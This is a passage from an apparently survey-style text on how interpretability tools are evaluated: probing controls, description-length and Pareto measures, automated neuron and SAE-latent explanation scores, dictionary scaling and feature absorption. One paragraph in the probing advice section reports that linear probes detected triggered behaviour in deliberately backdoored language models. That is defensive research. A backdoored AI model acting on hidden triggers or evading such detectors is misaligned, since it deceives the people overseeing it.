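A more basic reply is that mutual information is the wrong quantity. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text has, yet only the plain text is of any use to a reader without the key. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this example to argue that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They built on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which defines information relative to a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$:

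$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach. If the family contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so BERT's vectors can hold more of it than the raw sentence.

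This definition removes the paradox but still depends on the probe's capacity, since a larger family cannot raise the loss. The choice of capacity is now at least an explicit hypothesis about how the network stores the property. The definition also does not account for how much data a probe needs to find the best predictor in the family.

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, or only makes the word itself easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with conditional probing, which gives the probe the context-free word vector as well as the layer's vector, then subtracts the score of a probe given the word vector alone. This avoids penalizing a layer for discarding information that the word vector already supplies. On coarse tags, the usual baseline subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16,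 while conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20, so word identity explained about half of the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that word vectors lack persisted much deeper into the network, although part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade in later layers.

Pimentel, the first author of the original critique, revised it with Cotterell in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where pretrained encoders would serve no purpose. For many values of $N$, they train a probe on $N$ examples and measure how much it improves on a predictor given no representation. The resulting curve starts at zero and can go below it. With few labelled dependencies, fastText vectors improved predictions, but vectors from BERT and its relatives made them worse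 because probes on high-dimensional inputs overfitted. In English tagging, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the data grew. The theory predicts this, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so hold the same information about its tag.

Researchers are still studying the general problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), for example, proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

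### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for $n$ words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that assigns probability $p(y \mid x)$ to the correct label, she can send that label in about $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a near-certain one takes almost none. With no model and $K$ possible labels, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits.

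Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, though, so a fair count must include the cost of sending it. The online code does this indirectly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without a model. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until she has sent all $n$ labels. The total length is

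$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S = n$.

As a hypothetical example, take 800 words and four possible tags. One probe learns the real tags and another learns random ones.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per real tag | Bits per random tag | Total, real | Total, random |
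|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no labels | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 300 |
| All | | | | 500 | 1,000 |

Without a model, each set of labels would take 1,600 bits to send. If the two probes were equally accurate after training on all 800 labels, accuracy would not distinguish the tasks, but the random tags would take 1,000 bits to send rather than 500 because the probe learned them more slowly. If each final probe could encode all 800 labels in 160 bits, Voita and Titov would count the remaining 840 and 340 bits as the description length of the probes themselves.

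They also used a variational code, in which Alice does send the weights. Each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, and it takes more bits to send the further it is from a prior agreed in advance. Their prior favours zeros, so training also prunes neurons the probe does not need.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks on ELMo, using the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that had shown low selectivity.

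| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

*Accuracy in per cent, code length in thousands of bits.*

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but encoding the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits. On the first contextual layer, it took more than five times as many. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the tasks in the wrong order in eight settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Changing the random seed alone reversed the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

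The variational code gave similar lengths. On the first contextual layer, training with it reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. Training thus produced a suitably small probe, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

Description length also distinguished trained from random networks, though less sharply. Like Tenney and colleagues, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. On parts of speech, the first layer of the trained network reached 97.8% accuracy with a code of 192,000 bits, and that of the random network reached 95.7% with 294,000 bits. The word vectors alone reached 91.3% and needed 462,000 bits. Relative to the word vectors, the random layer achieved 68% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 62% of its saving in bits. For dependency labels, the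 shares were 72% and 68%. The two measures diverged more on semantic roles (who did what to whom), where the random layer achieved 31% of the accuracy gain but only 9% of the saving.

Code length still depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show why with an invented example. One representation is the correct label with occasional random errors, and the other is raw data from which a probe can learn to predict the label exactly, given enough examples. The noisy label has the shorter code on small datasets, but the raw data does on large ones. The same reversal occurred with ELMo. The word vectors had the shortest code with 461 labelled words, but the first contextual layer did with 474,838.

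Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and ask what it costs to reach it. One of their measures counts the examples needed. The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. With a target of 0.1, ELMo's first layer needed about 238,000 labelled words and the second about 475,000. The word vectors did not reach the target even with the whole dataset, so for them the method returns only a lower bound. Neither measure changes with dataset size once a probe has reached the target, but both still depend on the probe's architecture and training procedure, and somebody has to choose $\varepsilon$.

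Another weakness of the variational code is that a researcher could choose its prior to favour particular probes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which still uses description-length probes, notes that the bound depends strongly on the prior and the family of distributions used for the weights.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

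Description length combines accuracy and effort in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measured them separately in *Pareto Probing*. They trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. They summarise the frontier by the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, but advise showing the whole curve too.

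"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" (2020) measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, it shuffled the labels and recorded the probe's accuracy on the shuffled training set. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of the same word could have different labels, so the probe could not fit the data by learning one label per word.

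In the plots, when a tight limit on the nuclear norm kept probes simple, one-hot vectors gave the best tagging accuracy in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. This is probably because a simple probe can use little beyond word identity, which one-hot vectors supply in the plainest form. A dictionary lookup already tags 86% of English words correctly, so high accuracy here is weak evidence that one-hot vectors capture more grammar than BERT does.

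Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blamed the tasks and proposed full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. With complexity measured by shuffled labels, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for fixed random vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi, which has very little labelled text, it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

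Pareto probing removes the need to pick one probe size, but its curves depend on how complexity is defined. The nuclear norm penalises large weights without limiting which functions the probe can represent, while a rank limit restricts those functions directly. Training on shuffled labels measures what the probe can fit in practice. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call measuring probe complexity "a very open problem".

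### Control accuracy on a random network

Control tasks rest on the assumption that no network can have learned random labels in advance, so accuracy on them must come from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. They trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, with no separate classifier. They placed the prefix before the sentence and appended the word in question, and GPT-2 predicted the label as the next token. They compared this method with an MLP and a logistic regression, on the trained model and a copy with random weights.

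| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.6 on the real tags and 6.6 on the random ones.*

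The two controls give conflicting results for prompting. It barely beats guessing on the random network, which suggests that the prefix learns almost nothing by itself, but it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the control task, which suggests that it memorises the most.

Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by looking at control accuracy, which falls on the random network by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for logistic regression. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would not have changed. A trained network can evidently make words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their labels. In Voita and Titov's table, one MLP's accuracy on the random tags also varied, from 89.4% to 96.3%, depending on which ELMo layer it was trained on. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and comparing it across networks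 or layers does not hold the control fixed.

The random network is also a flawed measure of the prefix's capacity. A prefix works by steering the model's attention layers, which do nothing useful in a random network. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random model makes it harder for the prefix to learn the task, although the prefix still appears to learn the most common label. If so, a prefix attached to the trained model could still learn a good deal from the labels, and this control would not reveal it.

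### Current advice

No single measure replaced the others, and Barez and colleagues combine them in their guidance. They advise researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them against probes trained on random representations, and consider description length when weighing accuracy against complexity. They urge caution when a linear probe fails but an MLP succeeds. They also ask for control-task baselines, results for every layer instead of only the best one, and a check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to report the random-label and random-network baselines together.

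Barez and colleagues recommend interventions to test whether the network uses what a probe finds. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. In activation patching, researchers copy the relevant part of the activations from one input to another and see whether the output changes accordingly.

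The survey accepts using probes to show that a property is decodable, to compare layers, and to generate hypotheses for causal tests. It warns against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, and against judging a model's safety from probe results. Detection is a partial exception because a detector only has to separate two kinds of input reliably, and it can do so whether or not the network uses the direction the detector reads. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected triggered behaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 0.99.

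## The first automated explanation scores and their controls, 2023–2024

A probe needs labels, and for most neurons nobody knows which labels to try. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to score the descriptions. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because the models that did the grading are several generations old, but researchers still use the designs.

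### Simulating the neurons of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the strongest activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron's activations from this explanation alone on ten more excerpts, five with very strong activations and five random ones.

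Bills and colleagues used the simulation score, a correlation, as a substitute for a stricter test called ablation scoring. In that test, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs and measure how much the model's output changes. A score of 1 means the output stays the same, and 0 means the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), ablation took a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy.

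Most scores were low. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores fell with depth. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, so the neurons were not the only reason for the low scores. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation also raised scores.

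Bills and colleagues also took a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulation. After several rounds of this, the average score was 0.718, almost five times the average for neurons in that layer. In effect, this procedure trains a linear probe on labels from GPT-4. The high score shows that some direction in the layer matches a describable pattern, but the network may not use that direction.

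### Three trends with size

Bills and colleagues varied the sizes of the explaining, simulating and subject models in turn. Scores rose slowly with the ability of the explaining model. Larger simulating models also did better, though by human judgement they still fell short of people. Scores dropped sharply as the subject model grew.

The first two trends concern the scoring method. A neuron's activations are the same whichever model describes them, so a higher score cannot mean that the neuron has become easier to understand. A stronger explaining model may write a better description, which would be a real gain. But a stronger simulating model works from the same description as a weaker one, so its higher score reflects only better use of that description.

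The benefit of a stronger explaining model depended on how researchers presented the data. Bills and colleagues had listed every token with its activation value, one pair per line. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared this format with simpler ones, including a "summary" prompt that shows the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. The simulating model was a version of GPT-3.5 throughout.

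| Prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 explaining | Score, GPT-4 explaining | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |

*Scores are averages over randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. Ratings run from 1 to 5 and cover only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI data.*

GPT-4's explanations scored about a quarter higher than GPT-3.5's with the original prompt, but the difference disappeared with the summary prompt. Much of GPT-4's advantage on these neurons may therefore have come from handling an awkward format better. The comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on half as many neurons, and their simulating model may have been too weak to benefit from better explanations. The human raters, five of the paper's authors, still slightly preferred GPT-4's explanations with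 the summary prompt, though the difference is within the margin of error.

General ability may not be the best guide to choosing an explaining model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned several models to explain their own and other models' features, and found that a model explained its own features better than more capable models did.

The drop in scores for larger subject models is harder to interpret. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. If neurons in larger models respond to a more complicated mix of concepts, the drop reflects a property of the networks. But it could also come from the method, because GPT-4 saw only five short excerpts and wrote a brief explanation, whatever the size of the subject model. A neuron that responds to a subtle pattern across a long passage would score badly, even if an expert with more text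 could describe it well. Larger models may have more neurons like that.

These scores cannot show whether the gap between small and large subject models comes from the networks or from the scoring method. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a much stronger grader and more text. If the gap closed, the scoring method was probably the cause, but if it remained, the networks might really differ or the new grader might still be too weak. The trend doesn't carry over to SAE latents, since Heap and colleagues later found that their scores rose with the size of the subject model.

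### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether a high simulation score meant that an explanation was right. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on text matching the description and on nothing else. To test the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it matched the explanation.

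The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the text that the neurons fired on. The mean F1 score was 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The correlation between F1 and simulation scores was −0.1, but it would probably be weak in any case because every explanation in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1.

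Simulation can miss such errors because random excerpts rarely contain the text that would expose them, as with the vague description of the "span" latent. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", about one test in 200 will include it.

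They then asked whether a group of neurons with similar explanations would match an explanation better than one neuron does. They trained a linear probe on the group's activations to predict whether a string fits the explanation. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons | Probe | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with matching explanations | Difference |
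|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The F1 score for matching neurons rises from 0.56 to 0.73 as the probe uses more neurons, but the score for random neurons rises far more. With 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations barely improves on choosing them at random. Huang and colleagues take the shrinking difference to mean that they had already found most of the relevant neurons. Probe capacity accounts for it at least as well, because a probe with 16 inputs can reconstruct many concepts from neurons that have no special connection to them.

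They also tested whether the network uses these neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect, even for neurons with the highest-scoring explanations.

### Random directions and random weights

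When SAEs appeared in 2023, the first question was whether their latents scored better than other ways of dividing up the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al.) used simulation to score 150 latents at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It compared them with the same number of single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and components from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

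SAE latents scored far higher than all four in the early layers. By layer 4 their scores only matched ICA's, even though the researchers had run ICA on only a small amount of data because it was slow, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether SAEs or the scoring method worked less well in later layers. Later latents may respond to more complex patterns, and some may be easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

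SAE latents also benefit from thresholding, separately from their directions. Their bias is usually negative, so the ReLU sets weak activations to zero, which removes noise. In preliminary trials for the same project, the researchers gave random directions a negative bias and a ReLU, and the scores did not noticeably improve. When they removed the bias from the SAE latents, the latents still scored higher than the random directions. Thresholding alone therefore did not explain the SAE's higher scores.

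The trials also exposed a flaw in scoring explanations on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" distinguishes that passage from a random one, so it gets a good correlation without predicting any of the variation from token to token. On the residual stream, SAE latents scored no higher than single coordinates on the mixed excerpts, but they scored higher on either kind of excerpt alone.

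All of these baselines used a trained network, so they could not show whether the latents reflected anything the network had learned. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by training SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a version of it with random weights. The SAE for the random-weight transformer had many latents that each fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Its other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not find interpretations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

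People reached that conclusion by reading through latents. The difference could easily have been hidden in an average autointerp score, because single-token latents raise the average. In 2025, Heap and colleagues ran the random-weights control on larger models with automatic scores and found that trained and random networks differed much less.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* by using a task where the right answers are known. They studied small transformers trained to predict moves from transcripts of chess and Othello games. Because a simple program can work out the position after every move, they could check latents against many known facts, such as which piece stands on which square, without using a language model as grader.

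One score measured how well the best single latent predicted each fact about the board, averaged over all the facts. The other measured how much of the whole board could be reconstructed from latents that were almost always right when they fired. SAEs on the trained networks scored clearly higher than SAEs on networks with random weights.

This is consistent with the 2025 result because the two tests measure different things. A token in a game transcript describes one move, but the board position also depends on many earlier moves. A latent that fires on a single token captures little of the board, even if its autointerp score is high. However, the board-game test requires a complete list of facts to check, which nobody has for ordinary text.

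### Detection, fuzzing and the size of the grader

Simulation was too expensive to run on millions of latents. Partly for this reason, Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing in 2024. Both cost at least five times less than simulation because the scoring model only has to output yes or no. They also measured how much the scores depended on the models used.

| Model varied | Score | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
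|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Fuzzing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explaining | Detection | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Explaining | Simulation | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Scoring | Fuzzing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| Scoring | Detection | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
| Scoring | Simulation | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | – |

*Median scores. The simulation scores and the explanations written by people cover only about 100 latents.*

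Detection and fuzzing scores levelled off at Llama 70B, but simulation scores did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Llama 70B as the scoring model, and explanations written by people scored well above those from any language model. The plateau in the easier tests may therefore mean that yes-or-no questions no longer distinguish good explanations from very good ones. Paulo and colleagues add that they had tuned their prompts for Llama 70B, which could have lowered the scores of Claude's explanations.

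The agreement between scores also depended on the simulating model. When Claude replaced Llama 70B in that role, the rank correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the apparent disagreement between metrics was therefore noise from the weaker model.

Other choices in the pipeline changed the fuzzing score about as much as dictionary width did. Widening the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents raised the median score by 0.03. Showing the explaining model 40 examples instead of 10 raised it by 0.03, and drawing those examples from the whole activation range instead of only the top raised it by 0.04.

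The first of two baselines that tested the dictionary itself was an untrained SAE on the same trained network. It had 131,072 random directions, of which only the 50 most active counted on each token. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions and 0.76 for the trained SAE with the same number of latents. Applying a sparsity rule to arbitrary directions is therefore not enough for a good score. This control did not test a trained dictionary on an untrained network.

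The second baseline used the network's own neurons and ignored all but the most active on each token. Keeping 256 neurons gave a median score of 0.59 on Gemma 2 9B, and keeping 32 gave 0.62. The neurons were the same in both cases, so sparsity alone raised the score slightly. Comparisons between dictionaries with different L0 values need to account for this.

Paulo and colleagues also scored explanations of what a latent does to the output. They increased a latent's activation while the model generated text, then measured how much more plausible a scoring model found the explanation after reading that text. A large enough increase could make any latent look interpretable, because the model would produce the same few words every time. They therefore compared latents only at equal intervention strength, measured by the average change in the model's next-token probabilities. At equal strength,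 latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a latent that looks uninterpretable from its inputs may still have a clear effect on the output.

### Scoring latents without explanations

If the explaining model can shift a score this much, one remedy is to score latents without it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026, first released in 2025), Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

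The main test is intruder detection. The grader sees five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent and have their activating tokens marked. The other, the intruder, does not activate it and has random tokens marked. The grader has to pick out the intruder, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating snippets all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so researchers can score weak and strong activations separately.

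The human graders were Paulo and Belrose themselves. On 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, they were right 64% of the time, and 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The two people had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, but on only 40 latents, with three to five trials each. Where Claude and the human graders differed, Claude usually found the latent less interpretable, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

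The size of the grader still matters. Llama 70B, Gemini Flash 2.0 and QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, correlated with the human results at 0.76 to 0.80. Llama 8B correlated at only 0.52 and was right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. A researcher who used it would conclude that most of these latents were uninterpretable, though people could make sense of many of them.

Leaving out the explanation did not clearly improve agreement with people either. On the 105 latents, intruder detection by a language model had a correlation of 0.75 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing, which uses written explanations, and 0.48 for detection. Intruder detection is therefore useful more for its simplicity, with fewer prompts and settings to vary between studies, than for greater accuracy.

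Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute because it doesn't use a large language model. An embedding model with 400 million parameters turns each snippet into a vector, and a latent scores well if its activating snippets lie closer to one another than to other text. Fine-tuning the embedding model raised the method's correlation with human intruder detection from 0.42 to 0.78. They fine-tuned it on about 300 latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. This choice of latents may partly explain why the method's scores agree so closely with fuzzing, at 0.87, and it makes the method less independent of the older scores than it seems.

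None of these methods solves the problem of single-token latents. If "span" is marked in four snippets and a random word in the fifth, the intruder is obvious, and the latent scores almost perfectly without any written explanation. Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs from several models, all trained, so their results do not show how latents from a random network would score.

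## Wider dictionaries raise some scores and lower others, 2024–2026

A stronger grader can raise the scores of latents that have not changed. A wider dictionary contains different latents, so it may also describe the network better. But some scores would rise with width even if the description did not improve.

### Reconstruction cannot get worse

Take the best possible SAE with $m$ latents and an average L0 of $k$, and call its reconstruction error $E^*(m,k)$. Copy it into an SAE with one more latent, and give the extra latent an encoder bias so negative that it never fires. The copy produces the same reconstructions from the same active latents. The best SAE of the larger width is at least as good as this copy, so

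$$E^*(m+1,\,k) \;\le\; E^*(m,\,k)$$

Adding latents one at a time extends this to any greater width. The argument holds whether the activations come from a trained model, come from a random one, or are pure noise. Explained variance divides the error by the variance of the activations, which doesn't depend on the SAE, so the best explained variance cannot fall either.

The inequality concerns the best SAE at each width, and training may not find it. A wide dictionary trained on too little text could do worse than a narrow one. In practice, errors usually fall as width increases. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using the same amount of text and the same sparsity penalty for each. Five are shown here.

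| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered (against zeros) | Loss recovered (against the average activation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents happen to have the same L0, and the wider one has 36% less error. Loss recovered also rises, though the argument that it should is weaker. A wider SAE can copy a narrower one and keep its loss recovered, so the best achievable value cannot fall. But these SAEs were trained to minimise squared error, and the SAE with the least squared error may not best preserve the model's predictions.

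Much of the practice of judging SAEs by such curves goes back to Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the error as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active, $k$. With their constants filled in, it comes to roughly

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

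At $k = 32$, each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the first term. Going from 16,000 latents to 16 million, the size of their largest dictionary, lowers the predicted error from 0.51 to 0.30. The second term doesn't depend on width and looks like a floor. But an SAE wide enough to act as a lookup table would have no error, so the floor can only apply to the range of widths they fitted.

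OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* described these results as "smooth and predictable scaling". The other quality measures that Gao and colleagues introduced, such as how well short word patterns predict a latent's activity, also generally improved with size. They found that at a fixed $k$, a larger subject model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, so comparing subject models at one dictionary width puts the larger model at a disadvantage.

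*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported a similar curve for SAEs applied to text embeddings, using one dataset from astrophysics and one from machine learning. The error fell as a power of the width, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18 that grew with $k$. The exponent in Gao and colleagues' first term runs from 0.13 to 0.19 for $k$ between 16 and 64. The two fits aren't strictly comparable, since only one includes a floor. But a smooth curve is evidently not specific to GPT-4, and finding one is little evidence that the latents match what a network computes.

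### Narrower latents are easier to describe

Autointerp scores may not always rise with width, but feature splitting is a reason to expect them to. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it had split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Splitting a latent can make the scoring model's task easier. Suppose a latent fires on mathematical writing, and one text in twenty is a near miss, such as a physics lecture or a set of accounts. SAEBench tests a description on ten random sequences, so there is a 40% chance that at least one is a near miss. If the latent splits and one part fires only on matrix algebra, for which one text in a thousand is a near miss, the chance falls to 1%. The positive examples are also more alike, so a short description can cover them all. The scoring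 model therefore makes fewer mistakes, whether or not the network represents matrix algebra as a separate concept.

### How a general latent loses its exceptions

Feature absorption does more damage than feature splitting because it leaves a general latent with gaps that are hard to notice. People can still make sense of the latents that splitting produces.

Suppose a network represents "starts with A" as a direction $a$, and everything else about the word "apple" as a direction $p$. The two directions are orthogonal and have length 1. On "apple", the activation is $a + p$. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this perfectly, with two active latents and a total activation of 2. Another SAE could keep the "starts with A" latent but replace the other with one that points along $a + p$. This new latent can reconstruct "apple" equally well by itself, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$,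 or about 1.41. The "starts with A" latent then doesn't activate on "apple".

Training favours the second SAE because it is sparser. Its "starts with A" latent fires on words beginning with A, except "apple" and any others with their own latents. A wider dictionary has room for more of these specific latents, so the general latent may have more exceptions.

Someone reading the texts that activate the general latent would see nothing wrong, since they all contain a word beginning with A. An autointerp test would rarely detect the problem either, because the description "words starting with A" fails only if a negative example contains one of the absorbed words. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

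To measure absorption, they train a probe for each first letter on the subject model's activations, which gives a direction $p$ for that letter. Sparse probing then picks out the main latents for the letter. They allow more than one, so that an ordinary split doesn't count as absorption. On each word where the probe is right but the main latents account for less of $p$ than the activation contains, they compute

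$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

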